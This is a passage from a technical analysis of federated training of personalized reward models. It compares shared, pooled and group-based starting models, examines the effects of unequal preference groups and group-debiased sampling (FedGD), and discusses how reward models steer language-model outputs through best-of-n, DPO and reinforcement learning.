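| Pooled | 63.71 → 64.53 | 64.65 → 66.41 |
| Shared | 67.88 → 68.53 | 71.29 → 71.47 |

With the larger models, the shared start beat the pooled start by 4.0 and 5.1 points, which is stronger evidence than the 2.0-point gain with Qwen2-0.5B. However, no group design was tested on the larger models.

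Unlike the synthetic clients' shared model, the real annotators' shared model was already well above chance before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning added little (0.18 points, or three test pairs, with Gemma-2B). If the annotators had disagreed as strongly as G1 and G4 do, the shared model would have started near 50% and then improved sharply. The annotators seem to agree on most of what the model can predict, so these results provide little evidence about whether one model can serve people with opposite preferences.

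Kim's dissertation also compares the shared model with one FedAvg model per fixed group. On the synthetic data, the fixed-group models began with the highest accuracy, but the shared model overtook them after a little fine-tuning. On the real data, with three groups, the fixed-group models were less accurate than the shared model at every point. The dissertation reports these results mostly as curves and rankings, and it gives the number of test pairs per client as 50 in one place and 40 in another.

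### How averaging can keep what clients share

Kim and colleagues' explanation is that predicting a preference requires both noticing how two responses differ in style and knowing which style the client likes. Clients agree on how the responses differ but not on which style is better, so averaging their models strengthens what they agree on and cancels out their conflicting preferences.

A toy model with two trainable numbers makes this concrete. The detector u is how strongly the model registers a difference in style, and v is which style it favors. Let d be 1 when the first explanation is elementary and the second is PhD-level. The reward margin of the first over the second is

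m = u · v · d.

Suppose the schoolchild, who prefers the elementary explanation, and the physicist, who prefers the other, both receive u = 1 and v = 0. Each takes two ordinary gradient steps with a step size of 1:

1. At a margin of zero, training pushes with strength 0.5. The child's v moves to 0.5 and the physicist's to −0.5. Neither client's u moves, because with v = 0 a change in u has no effect on the margin.
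2. Each client's margin is now 0.5 in the direction it prefers, so the strength is 1 − σ(0.5) ≈ 0.38. The values of v move on to 0.88 and −0.88. This time u moves too. The child gains by making a positive margin larger and the physicist by making a negative margin larger, and both need a higher u for that. Each raises u by 0.5 × 0.38, to 1.19.
3. The server averages the two models and gets u = 1.19 and v = 0.

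The averaged model still can't predict either client's choice, but its detector is stronger, which makes fine-tuning faster. After one step, a client that starts from u = 1 and v = 0 reaches a margin of 0.5, while one that starts from u = 3 and the same v reaches 4.5. This is because a larger u makes v move further and increases the effect of each change in v on the margin.

The second local step is essential. If the clients returned their models after one step, the server would average v back to zero with u unchanged, which is the model it had sent. Pooled training has the same problem because a batch with pairs from both clients pushes v in opposite directions, so v never moves far enough for both clients' pairs to raise u.

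The detector and the preference also have to be separate weights. If one weight encoded both, the two clients' opposite values would average to zero, erasing what they had learned.

### Independent theory

Two earlier mathematical studies support this explanation, though neither is about reward models. Saunshi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) analyze almost the same situation in *A Sample Complexity Separation between Non-Convex and Convex Meta-Learning*. A learner has to predict a number from many inputs, and the correct weights are w in half of the tasks and −w in the other half. Saunshi et al. prove that for a model with one layer of weights, no starting point is better than zero, even after training on unlimited tasks. The number of examples needed for a new task then grows with the number of inputs.

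With two layers, the Reptile method can find a much better starting point. Reptile trains on one task, moves the starting point part of the way toward the result, and repeats this with other tasks. This is much like FedAvg with one client per round. From that starting point, the number of examples needed to learn a new task no longer depends on the number of inputs. The guarantee assumes that the learner adapts only the second layer to the new task, which in the toy model would mean keeping u fixed and changing v.

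Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *FedAvg with Fine Tuning*, prove a related result for FedAvg itself. In their setting, each client's correct weights are a different combination of a few shared directions. FedAvg finds these directions if clients take at least two local steps per round, but not if they take only one.

Their proof requires clients' differences from the average client to cover every shared direction. Kim and colleagues' balanced groups meet this condition. If elementary and humorous each count as +1 and their opposites as −1, the groups are at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which average to zero and vary equally along both axes. The ten clients within a single group don't vary at all, so the theorem wouldn't apply to a model that only they trained. In this theory, disagreement between clients helps the server identify which features matter.

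Collins and colleagues assume linear regression and exact gradients, a very different setting from a language model trained on 1,200 pairs per client. They also tested image classifiers on CIFAR-100, where each client held five of the 100 classes. When they fine-tuned the trained models on a different dataset, the early layers changed much less if clients had taken several local steps per round than if they had taken one. This suggests that those layers had already learned generally useful features.

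These studies explain how a shared model can learn from clients with opposite preferences, but neither compares it with one model per group, so they don't show that it is better. Collins and colleagues cite a result for strongly convex losses, a simpler class of problem, that either FedAvg with fine-tuning or having each client train alone is best, depending on how much clients differ.

### Flatness and headroom

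Kim and colleagues use two measurements to explain why the shared model adapts so quickly. The gradient quotient measures how much the gradient changes after one step. For a layer with n adapter weights, it is

GQ = (1/n) Σ |g′ᵢ / gᵢ − 1|,

where gᵢ is the gradient for weight i before a plain gradient step and g′ᵢ is the gradient after it. If a gradient goes from 4.0 to 3.6, that weight contributes 0.1. If it goes from 4.0 to −0.4, the weight contributes 1.1, and the next step would partly undo the last one. A low quotient means that successive steps keep pointing the same way, which Kim and colleagues call flatness.

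Headroom measures whether one step on a client's training data helps with a particular held-out pair:

H = −η ⟨∇m, g⟩.

Here η is the step size, g is the gradient of the client's training loss, and ∇m is the gradient of the held-out pair's margin. The result approximates how much the step raises that margin. A positive value means the step moves the model toward the right prediction for that pair, though perhaps not far enough to make the prediction correct.

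The table gives both measurements for the 200-round models, before fine-tuning unless stated otherwise.

| | Pooled | True group | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient quotient | 1.14 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Average margin, pairs predicted correctly | +16.00 | +22.88 | +2.38 |
| Average margin, pairs predicted wrongly | −15.77 | −12.39 | −2.34 |
| Wrong pairs with positive headroom | 62.02% | 59.51% | 96.00% |
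| Wrong pairs corrected after 10 steps | 21.49% | 25.77% | 91.99% |
| Correct pairs still correct after 10 steps | 82.32% | 97.28% | 94.01% |

The shared model's small margins explain much of its speed. Training weights each pair by 1 − σ(m), where m is the pair's margin. For correct pairs, this weight is 0.085 at the shared model's margin of +2.38 and about 0.0000001 at the pooled model's +16, so the pooled model's correct pairs have practically no influence on its training. For wrong pairs, the weight is 0.91 at the shared model's −2.34 and almost exactly 1 at the pooled model's −15.77. The pooled model's wrong pairs get slightly more weight, but their margins have to rise almost seven times as far before the predictions become correct.

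The flatness is harder to explain. Small margins alone can't produce a tenfold difference in the quotient, although Kim and colleagues attribute the flatness to them, arguing that the gradient changes slowly near a margin of zero. The loss of a single pair doesn't follow that pattern. If a step raises the margin by 1, the gradient with respect to the margin shrinks by 61% for a correct pair at +2.38 and by 63% at +16. For a wrong pair, it shrinks by 13% at −2.34 and hardly at all at −15.77.

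One possible cause is the division by gᵢ, because a model that has already fitted most of its training pairs has gradients close to zero, and dividing by them makes small changes look large. Another is that one step may move the margins further in some models than in others. Kim and colleagues took the quotient from MetaInit, a 2019 method for choosing a network's initial weights. According to *GradInit* (2021), MetaInit was designed to work on random inputs before any training, so using the quotient to compare trained models goes beyond its original purpose.

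The correction rates also compare different kinds of pairs. A true-group model gets only 8% of pairs wrong, and these are probably the difficult ones, such as a joke that nobody would recognize as one. The shared model gets half wrong, and most of those are easy pairs on which it favors the other side. So the shared model would correct a higher share of its errors even if the two models adapted equally well.

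### Would gentler training help the other models?

The pooled model's margins suggest that its training went badly. When clients are evenly split on each axis, a pooled model does best on held-out pairs with a margin of zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. The actual model was no more accurate than guessing but extremely confident. Its margin averaged −15.77 on the half of the pairs it got wrong, so its average loss was at least 7.8. It may have memorized the labels of individual training pairs, because there was nothing more general to learn.

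A lower learning rate or earlier stopping would probably shrink those margins. But the pooled model might still be a poor starting point, because it would also need a strong detector, and the toy model suggests that mixed batches don't produce one.

Kim and colleagues had clients take 1, 5, 15 or 30 local steps per round on the balanced synthetic data, using either the normal learning rate or one ten times smaller. At the normal rate, the shared model's lead over the pooled model after ten fine-tuning steps grew with the number of local steps. At the smaller rate, that pattern largely disappeared. Kim's dissertation reports the same experiment after 80 fine-tuning steps, and adds that the shared and pooled models behaved alike when clients took only one local step per round.

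So the shared model's advantage depends on the training settings. Kim and colleagues conclude that clients have to adapt enough to their own data before the server averages their models. The toy model is consistent with this. Two local steps raise u by 0.0024 at a step size of 0.1, about 77 times less than the 0.19 at a step size of 1. The theorem of Collins and colleagues also supports this. Their bound on the number of rounds grows with 1/(α²τ), where α is the step size and τ the number of local steps, so a step size ten times smaller raises the bound a hundredfold. The real effect should be less extreme here because the clients use AdamW, which rescales its steps. Still, 30 steps at the lower rate move a client only about as far as three steps at the normal one.

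If this explanation is right, the advantage shrank because the shared model got worse, and more rounds at the lower rate might restore the advantage. It could also have shrunk because training at the lower rate made the pooled model a better starting point. Training at more learning rates, each time until accuracy stops improving, could show which explanation is right.

The sweep also leaves out the true-group models, so it doesn't test whether gentler training would help them. They start at 92% accuracy and need only three more points to match the shared model after 80 steps.

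### Did the group models get a fair trial?

Three of the four kinds of group model in these experiments had a clear disadvantage, and the fourth, soft fusion, did worse than one would expect from its design.

Each true-group model trains on 12,000 pairs from its ten clients, while the shared model trains on 48,000. A model can learn to detect elementary language from all 48,000 pairs, whichever side the clients prefer, and this alone might explain a lead of three points. Having less data per model is a disadvantage of splitting clients into groups, but it isn't evidence that a flat starting point matters. The disadvantage would shrink if each group had plenty of data.

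In Kim's dissertation, four equal groups split the 200 training rounds, so each fixed-group model gets only 50. If five clients take part in every round, each client trains in 25 rounds on average under both designs. That is fair to the clients, but the server updates each group model only a quarter as often as it would update a shared model. The group models might have done better with 200 rounds each, but that would have taken four times as many rounds in total.

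Hard clustering probably performs poorly because its group models update slowly, moving only about 3% of the way toward the clients' models in each round. The results fit this explanation. If Kim and colleagues' 400-round run recovered the four true groups, as the dissertation's run did, its models should have approached the true-group models' 92% accuracy before fine-tuning, but they reached only 68.80%. The low accuracy is therefore stronger evidence against this way of training group models than against giving clients group models at all.

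Soft fusion's result is more puzzling. After ten steps, it reached 62.40%, while the shared model reached 92.45%. The server mixes soft fusion's group models twice in every round, which should keep them close together and make them act much like a single shared model. Soft fusion's unusual starting values may explain the gap, but Kim and colleagues didn't test that.

The dissertation and the paper also aren't independent. They share an author, the datasets and much of the code, which builds on FedBiscuit's published code. An error in the shared code could affect both. No other group seems to have repeated the comparison with reward models.

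Other researchers haven't settled on a single starting model either. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park and colleagues (2024) propose two ways to learn several reward models from people who disagree, one based on a shared representation and one on clustering. In *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues argue that clients with different data ideally need one model each, but that a server can't maintain hundreds or thousands of models. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, because fine-tuning a shared model gives every client its own model while the server keeps only one.

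A direct test would be to train one FedAvg model for each true group for the full 200 rounds, using several learning rates and random seeds. Each group's model would be compared with the shared model after 0, 10 and 80 local steps. Repeating the test with four times as many clients in each group would show how much of the shared model's lead comes from having more data.

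## What goes wrong when one preference group is larger, and can sampling repair it?

With four equal groups, the shared model adapted quickly because opposite preferences canceled out in the average. Real groups will rarely be equal, so Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 clients each in G1 and G2, which prefer elementary explanations, and five each in G3 and G4, which prefer PhD-level ones. After 200 rounds, the shared model predicted 61.80% of held-out choices before fine-tuning and 61.75% after ten local steps.

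### A model that has taken sides

The table compares this model with the one trained on equal groups. The last column shows results for a model trained on the unequal groups with a different way of sampling clients, described below.

| After 200 rounds | Equal groups | 15/15/5/5 | 15/15/5/5, groups sampled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 50.40% | 61.80% | 54.95% |
| Accuracy after 10 steps | 93.45% | 61.75% | 92.35% |
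| Average margin, pairs predicted correctly | +2.38 | +27.90 | +3.59 |
| Average margin, pairs predicted wrongly | −2.34 | −27.02 | −3.65 |
| Wrong pairs with positive headroom | 96.00% | 96.74% | 93.44% |
| Wrong pairs corrected after 10 steps | 91.99% | 2.09% | 90.62% |
| Gradient quotient | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

With unequal groups, a local step still raises the margins of 97% of the misranked pairs. But the margins have to rise almost 12 times as far as with equal groups, and ten steps are not enough.

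The starting accuracy of 61.80% is close to the best one model can do for this population without knowing who is asking. On pairs that differ in level, a model that always favors elementary explanations is right for 30 of the 40 clients, or 75%. On pairs that differ in humor, clients are evenly split, so it can't beat 50%. The average of these two rates is 62.5%.

The model seems to have favored jokes as well as elementary explanations. If it had favored elementary explanations but been neutral about jokes, it would have scored about 75% in G1 and G2 and 25% in G3 and G4. It scored 98% in G1 and about 10% in G4. The margins also suggest that it favored jokes. About two-thirds of the wrong pairs should be humor pairs, and if those had margins near zero, the average would hardly reach −27.

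Kim and colleagues argue that the larger groups pull the model toward their preferences. That explains the result on the level axis but not on the humor axis, which had 20 clients on each side. Imbalance on one axis may make a model overconfident on both, or this run may have drifted.

### Three schoolchildren and one physicist

The toy model from the previous section, with detector u and preference v, shows how a majority shifts the average. The margin for the elementary explanation is u · v. Suppose three schoolchildren and one physicist start from u = 1 and v = 0 and take two gradient steps of size 1. As before, every client raises u to 1.19, each child moves v to 0.88, and the physicist moves it to −0.88.

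The average of v is now (3 × 0.88 − 0.88) / 4 = 0.44. It would be zero if the two sides were equal in size. The elementary explanation therefore leads by a margin of 1.19 × 0.44 = 0.52, which a second round raises to 1.03. The detector still gets stronger, but the physicist has to undo this margin before fine-tuning can help.

If everyone's pairs were pooled and training took ordinary gradient steps, the margin m would stop growing fairly soon. The children's pairs push m up with strength 1 − σ(m), which shrinks as m grows, while the physicist's push it down with strength σ(m), which grows. They balance when 3 × (1 − σ(m)) = σ(m), at m = log 3 ≈ 1.1.

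The real model's margins were about 25 times as large. This may be partly because AdamW rescales steps. If all four clients took steps of the same size, v would keep moving toward the children's side by half a step each time, however confident the model already was. Kim and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Sampling each group equally

Kim and colleagues then had the server sample one client from each of the four true groups in every round, plus a fifth client at random from all 40. After 200 rounds with ten local steps, the shared model reached 92.35%, slightly above the true-group models' 91.50%, and every group passed 90%.

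Under ordinary sampling, a round of five clients contains an average of 3.75 elementary clients and 1.25 PhD-level clients. With equal sampling, the averages are 2.75 and 2.25. Elementary clients keep a small majority because the fifth client is more likely to come from the larger group.

The server could instead keep ordinary sampling and give minority clients more weight when it averages the returned models. But about 22% of ordinary rounds contain no PhD-level client, so weighting cannot help in those rounds.

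### Do more rounds have the same effect?

The problem largely disappeared when Kim and colleagues trained for 400 rounds with ordinary sampling. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 15/15/5/5 split. FedGD has to find the groups itself.

| Starting model | No fine-tuning | 10 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 50.25 | 51.30 | 58.70 |
| Pooled | 56.00 | 56.90 | 62.60 |
| True group | 92.30 | 91.70 | 91.60 |
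| Shared | 55.60 | 90.55 | 93.80 |
| Hard clustering, four models | 78.45 | 77.85 | 80.80 |
| Soft fusion, four models | 56.50 | 75.95 | 86.20 |
| FedGD, four groups | 54.95 | 92.35 | 93.75 |

After ten steps, the ordinary shared model reached 90.55%, compared with 61.75% at 200 rounds. Kim and colleagues conclude that imbalance slows federated training but doesn't prevent it from working. The shared model's accuracy before fine-tuning fell from 61.80% to 55.60% with the extra training, so it probably became less biased toward the majority's preferences.

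It isn't clear why this happened, since Kim and colleagues don't report margins for the 400-round model. The 200-round result could also be an unusually bad point in one run. Measuring accuracy every 20 rounds, for several random seeds, would show whether the shared model reliably recovers and how long it takes.

Both group designs did better with unequal groups than with equal ones, where both reached about 71% after 80 steps. Part of hard clustering's gain may not come from grouping, because a model that leans toward the majority is right more often from the start when one group is larger. Both designs still finished well below the shared model.

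### Why Kim's dissertation found no problem

Kim's dissertation also tested unequal groups, with 5, 15, 15 and 5 clients in G1 to G4. There the shared model remained the best starting point after only 200 rounds, which seems to contradict the later result. Counting clients by style instead of by group offers an explanation:

| Clients in G1/G2/G3/G4 | Elementary | PhD-level | Humorous | Non-humorous |
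|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/10/10/10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5/15/15/5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 15/15/5/5 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

In the dissertation's split, the groups differ in size but each style has 20 supporters. Each synthetic pair differs in only one style, so a client's taste in humor doesn't affect its choice on a pair that differs in level. Opposite preferences can therefore still cancel out on both axes. Only the 15/15/5/5 split has a majority on an axis.

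This is an inference from the group definitions, and neither work compares the two splits. If it is right, group-debiased sampling should make little difference with the 5/15/15/5 split, and this would be easy to test.

The dissertation's comparison has other weaknesses. It shows the results only as curves, and the fixed-group models for the two small groups trained for just 25 rounds each. Hard clustering also failed to recover the true groups, splitting G3 in the plain version and G4 in the version that balances group sizes.

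### How FedGD finds the groups

Sampling each group equally requires a server to know which client belongs to which group. FedGD spends the first half of training finding out. With 400 rounds in total, it goes like this:

1. The server starts K temporary group models and a reference model from untrained adapters, and assigns clients to groups at random.
2. In each round, it samples clients so that every current group is equally represented. Each client receives its group's model, trains it and returns it.
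3. The server averages all the models that a group's clients have returned since the last reassignment, and moves the group model 60% of the way toward this average.
4. It sets the reference model to the plain average of all the models returned in that round.
5. Every 20 rounds, all clients test all K group models on their validation pairs and join the group whose model gives the lowest loss. The server then resets every group model to the reference model.
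6. After round 200, the clients choose once more. The server drops empty groups and freezes the rest.
7. The server discards all these models and trains one new model for the remaining 200 rounds, using group-debiased sampling over the frozen groups.
8. Every client downloads the finished model and fine-tunes it.

Suppose that in step 3 a weight in a group model is 0.20, and the group's clients have returned 0.30, 0.50 and 0.40 for it since the last reassignment. These values average 0.40, so the new weight is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.32. Averaging over several rounds helps because few of a group's clients take part in any one round.

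The reset in step 5 removes what a group model learned from clients that have since left the group. Afterward, the group models differ only in what they learned from their current members. Chance differences between the random groups then grow from one test to the next, as they do after FedBiscuit's warm-up. The groups stopped changing by about round 100 with the 15/15/5/5 split and round 140 with equal groups.

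### Two-level averaging

In the second half of training, the server averages the returned models first within each group, in proportion to each client's data, and then equally across groups. For example, suppose five clients return these values for one weight:

| Group | Training pairs | Returned value |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 300 | 0.20 |
| G1 | 100 | 0.60 |
| G2 | 400 | 0.50 |
| G3 | 100 | 0.90 |
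| G4 | 100 | 0.70 |

G1's average is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30. The new value is the unweighted average of the four groups, (0.30 + 0.50 + 0.90 + 0.70) / 4 = 0.60. Averaging all five clients in proportion to their data would give 0.48, because G1 and G2 have the lowest averages and hold 80% of the pairs.

All synthetic clients have the same amount of data, so for them the rule only stops a group with two clients in a round from counting twice. It could matter much more for real annotators, because some judged far more pairs than others.

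Kim and colleagues never test two-level averaging separately from equal sampling. They say that the experiment with known groups changed only the sampling, but also that FedGD is exactly the same procedure once it has found the true groups. These claims can't both be strictly true, since one group always has two of the five clients. FedGD with four groups recovered the true groups, and its results are identical to those of the experiment with known groups, so the two reports of 92.35% are not independent evidence.

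### Does it matter how many groups the server looks for?

A server wouldn't know how many groups to expect. Kim and colleagues tried two, three and four groups with the 15/15/5/5 split. The third column below gives the weight of elementary-level clients relative to PhD-level clients in the average, calculated from the groups FedGD found.

| K | Groups found | Elementary : PhD-level | Average margin, wrong pairs | After 10 steps | After 80 steps |
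|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | G1 with G2, G3 with G4 | 1 : 1 | −2.94 | 91.00% | 93.50% |
| 3 | G1, G2, G3 with G4 | 2 : 1 | −4.18 | 92.80% | 93.65% |
| 4 | G1, G2, G3, G4 | 1 : 1 | −3.65 | 92.35% | 93.75% |

With two groups, FedGD separated clients by level and ignored humor. This worked almost as well as finding all four groups, which supports the idea that the server has to balance the styles rather than the groups themselves.

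More surprisingly, with three groups the model adapted as well as the others, even though elementary clients still had twice the weight of PhD-level ones. So the weights don't have to be equal. It may be enough for the minority to take part in nearly every round, or adaptation may start to suffer somewhere between a 2:1 and a 3:1 majority.

For the real annotators, accuracy after 240 steps was 64.47% with two groups, 64.77% with three and 64.41% with four. The gap between the highest and lowest is about six test pairs. This could mean that FedGD is robust to the choice of K, or that grouping hardly matters for these annotators. Running FedGD with random groups would help distinguish these explanations, because random groups keep the two-level averaging but contain no information about preferences.

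### Starting again for the second half

Kim and colleagues tried continuing from the reference model after its 200 rounds of training, but this gave lower accuracy than starting fresh. With the 15/15/5/5 split, accuracy after ten steps was 91.00% when continuing and 92.35% with a fresh start. With equal groups, it was 87.95% and 94.55%, a difference of 132 test pairs.

Kim and colleagues think the reference model keeps a bias from the early rounds, when the groups were still unreliable. This fits the larger loss with equal groups, where the groups took longer to settle. Another possible cause is that the reference model averages clients that started the round from different group models, which ordinary FedAvg never does. With equal groups, the model trained from the reference also did worse than the ordinary shared model (92.45%), even though both had 400 rounds of federated training.

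### How certain are FedGD's gains?

The table compares FedGD with the shared model in every setting where both had 400 rounds. The standard error, in percentage points, assumes the two models make independent errors.

| Setting | Local steps | Shared | FedGD | Difference | In test pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 10 | 92.45% | 94.55% | +2.10 | +42 | 0.8 |
| Equal groups | 80 | 94.70% | 94.30% | −0.40 | −8 | 0.7 |
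| 15/15/5/5 | 10 | 90.55% | 92.35% | +1.80 | +36 | 0.9 |
| 15/15/5/5 | 80 | 93.80% | 93.75% | −0.05 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Real annotators, Qwen2-0.5B | 80 | 61.53% | 61.71% | +0.18 | +3 | 1.7 |
| Real annotators, Qwen2-0.5B | 240 | 63.00% | 64.41% | +1.41 | +24 | 1.6 |
| Real annotators, Qwen 1.5B | 240 | 68.53% | 70.29% | +1.76 | +30 | 1.6 |
| Real annotators, Gemma-2B | 240 | 71.47% | 72.35% | +0.88 | +15 | 1.5 |

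On the synthetic data, FedGD adapts slightly faster but has no advantage after 80 steps. The gains after ten steps are more than twice their standard errors, but those standard errors don't include the variation between training runs. The ordinary shared model for equal groups scored 93.45% after 200 rounds and 92.45% after 400, so scores can differ by a percentage point even when the method is the same.

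When the groups are equal in size, there is no majority to correct, so the gain may come from a steadier mix of clients across rounds. If the server samples five of the 40 clients at random, they split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 on level in about a third of rounds. If it samples one client from each of the four groups and a fifth from any group, they split 3 to 2 in every round.

For the real annotators with Qwen2-0.5B, the gain is 24 of 1,700 test pairs, less than one standard error. Testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, because only the pairs on which they disagree count. But the gain would be statistically significant only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 150 pairs, or 9%. Two models with about 64% accuracy that were fine-tuned from different starting points probably disagree more often than that.

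FedGD was ahead with all three base models, which is mildly encouraging, but the three comparisons share the same annotators, so they aren't independent tests. Repeating the comparison with five or ten random seeds instead of one would be the easiest way to settle whether FedGD's lead is real.

In these comparisons, FedGD uses more downloads, but its final model trains for only 200 rounds. With the 15/15/5/5 split, FedGD scores almost 31 points higher than the ordinary shared model does after 200 rounds.

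### Is equal weight for groups fair?

With the 15/15/5/5 split, weighting the four groups equally gives each client in a small group 5% of the total weight and each client in a large group 1.7%. Someone who thinks fairness means giving every client equal weight would object.

In these experiments, the majority loses little if clients fine-tune. Every group passed 90% accuracy within ten steps, and after 80 steps the average was the same as for the ordinary shared model. But for clients that can't fine-tune, such as new users who haven't labeled anything, a model that leans toward the majority is right 62% of the time, and a neutral one about 50%.

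Equal sampling also makes clients in small groups train more often. A client in G3 or G4 trains in about 45 of 200 rounds, compared with about 18 for a client in G1 or G2. The server therefore receives two and a half times as many updates from each minority client, and these clients may have more reason to want privacy.

Equal weight doesn't guarantee equal results either. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) studies this problem for a single language model shared by many groups. Each group scores the model's answers, and the server combines the scores into a reward for training. A plain average gives every group the same weight but can still leave some groups badly served. Training only on the lowest score ignores the other groups.

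The method gives more weight to groups whose past scores are low. The server keeps a running average h of each group's scores, which lie between 0 and 1, and sets the group's weight in proportion to exp((1 − h) / 0.1). If two groups have averages of 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are 12% and 88%. When the scores are nearly equal, the server uses a plain average instead. It would do this even if one group scored every answer 0.75 and the other scored every answer 0.65, so a noticeable gap can remain.

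Srewa and colleagues report that this adaptive weighting improved the result for the worst-served group by up to 28% over plain averaging. They evaluate the model against predicted survey answers rather than people's actual answers, and they don't personalize it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also tests similar adaptive weights and reports better results for the worst-served groups without a loss in overall performance.

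A federated server could use the same idea to sample more clients from groups whose reward models are least accurate after fine-tuning. But some people's choices are harder to predict, and a group that often chooses almost at random would keep getting extra weight without benefiting from it. *PAFO* (2026), a method for personalized reward models, avoids this by first training a separate model for each group to estimate how well that group could be served. It then gives more weight to groups that are far below their own estimates. In a federated system, training those separate models would take additional rounds.

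Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model serves some clients poorly. For the real annotators, the standard deviation of accuracy across clients was lower with FedGD than with the shared model for Qwen2-0.5B (6.79 points versus 9.10), but higher for Qwen 1.5B (8.35 versus 7.86) and Gemma-2B (7.44 versus 6.98). A smaller spread would suggest a fairer outcome, but with only 50 test pairs per client, chance alone would produce a spread of six to seven points, so these figures are weak evidence about fairness.

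Sampling also can't help people who aren't clients. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* examines nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity, and finds that reward models can agree considerably more with some groups than with others. It notes that the people who label preference data are often an uneven sample because of gaps in access and participation. FedGD forms groups by preference, so it could balance them perfectly and still miss most older users.

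### Clients who fit no group

FedGD assigns each client to a single group, even if the client's preferences vary by topic. A wrong assignment does less harm than in hard clustering because every client still receives the same starting model, and the assignment affects only how often the client trains and how much weight its update gets.

Clients with rare tastes face a different problem, because the shared model may never learn to detect what they care about. Suppose one of the 15 clients in G1 cares mainly about brevity. With only 1/60 of the total weight, it might have to learn to detect brevity from its own data. If FedGD gave this client its own group, the client would train in every round and have a quarter of the weight. That would be useful if the taste is real but risky if the client's labels are careless or malicious. A minimum group size would limit the risk, but the smallest minorities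 would not get their own groups.

Koo and colleagues don't sort clients into strict groups, because a client's preference vector z can lie anywhere between the typical tastes. Clients with little data can't estimate z well on their own, and in earlier methods the estimates tended to become the same uninformative vector for every client. Koo and colleagues therefore let each client learn from similar clients by pulling its estimate of z toward a weighted mixture of its peers' estimates. Each client has its own weights, so a client between two groups can give weight to both.

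The correction that z makes to the selector's logits doesn't depend on the two responses, so a fixed z pushes every choice toward option A or every choice toward option B. It is hard to see how this could express a preference, such as one for harmless answers, unless the model infers z separately for each pair.

Unequal groups also cause a problem when the server clusters clients. To keep different preferences apart, the server sorts clients into clusters of equal size and pulls each client's z toward the typical vector of its cluster. If 30 clients prefer helpful answers, 10 prefer harmless ones and there are two clusters, each cluster must contain 20 clients. Ten of the clients who prefer helpful answers would then be grouped with those who prefer harmless ones, and their z would be pulled in the wrong direction.

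## How does a client's reward model change what its language model writes?

A reward model only rates text. Its ratings change what a client reads when someone uses them to choose among a language model's finished responses or to train the language model.

### Choosing the best of n responses

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to one prompt, and the device shows the user the one that the client's reward model ranks highest. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, and the language model writes four responses:

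- A is elementary, with a joke.
- B is elementary, without a joke.
- C is PhD-level, without a joke.
- D is PhD-level, with a joke.

One client belongs to G1, which likes elementary and humorous text, and the other to G4, which likes the opposite. A scalar reward model would score the four responses separately and take the highest. A binary selector can't score a lone response, so it needs a tournament:

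| Comparison | Client in G1 | Client in G4 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins | B wins |
| C against D | D wins | C wins |
| Final | A beats D | C beats B |

Both clients run the same language model, but one reads A and the other reads C.

A knockout tournament among n candidates takes n − 1 comparisons, so four candidates need three. Running each comparison in both orders doubles that to six passes through the selector, while a scalar model needs four. If the selector's choices form a cycle, the winner depends on how the candidates are paired.

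Errors accumulate over the tournament. If a selector gets each comparison right 94% of the time, the best of four responses has a 0.94² ≈ 88% chance of winning its two comparisons, and the best of 16 has a 78% chance of winning its four. At 64% accuracy, about what FedGD reached for real annotators with Qwen2-0.5B, these chances fall to 41% and 17%, compared with 25% and 6% for a random pick. These calculations assume that errors are independent and all pairs are equally hard. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, reports best-of-n accuracy separately from pair accuracy and counts a success only if the preferred response ranks above every alternative.

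Best-of-n adds no traffic once the client has its reward model, but the device has to generate n responses for every prompt. Best-of-n also can't produce anything the language model wouldn't write by itself. If only 10% of the language model's explanations are PhD-level, four samples include at least one 34% of the time.

### Training the language model

A client can train its language model once instead of generating extra responses for every prompt. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the language model writes pairs of responses, the reward model labels the better one in each pair, and the language model trains on the labeled pairs. DPO needs only the label, so a selector suits it well. The reward model can label far more pairs than the user could, and these pairs resemble what the language model writes.

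In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

with π and π_ref as in DPO. The second term penalizes moving too far from the frozen model π_ref, and β sets how strong the penalty is.

This objective requires a reward for a single response, which a selector doesn't provide. To adapt the selector, the frozen model can write a comparison response y₀ for each prompt, and the reward can be the selector's logit for y minus its logit for y₀. This requires one more response per prompt and a longer input for each rating.

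| Route | Added work on the device | Added traffic | Can it use a selector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n responses and their ratings for every prompt | None | Yes, with a tournament |
| DPO | Writing and labeling pairs, then training on them | None | Yes, directly |
| Reinforcement learning | Repeated writing, rating and training | None | Yes, with a comparison response |

The table covers the case where the language model runs on the client's device. If the server trained a personal language model instead, the client could label pairs of responses that the server sends. With 42,782 prompts and 2 KB for each prompt and its two responses, the client would download about 86 MB and return about 5 KB of labels. The labels would reveal the client's taste to the server.

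The size of the reward margin matters only for reinforcement learning, because best-of-n and DPO with these labels depend only on which response ranks higher. Under the objective above, the best possible language model multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by e^(m/β), where m is the margin between them. At β = 1, a margin of 2.4 gives a factor of 11, and a margin of 27 gives about 500 billion. Kim and colleagues' shared models had average margins of about these sizes before fine-tuning, depending on whether the groups were balanced. Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore lead to very different language models unless the developer rescales their rewards.

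### Many selectors, one language model

In FedBiscuit, Wu and colleagues keep the prompts on the server, where a language model writes the responses. The selectors vote on each pair of responses, and the server uses the majority labels to train one language model with DPO.

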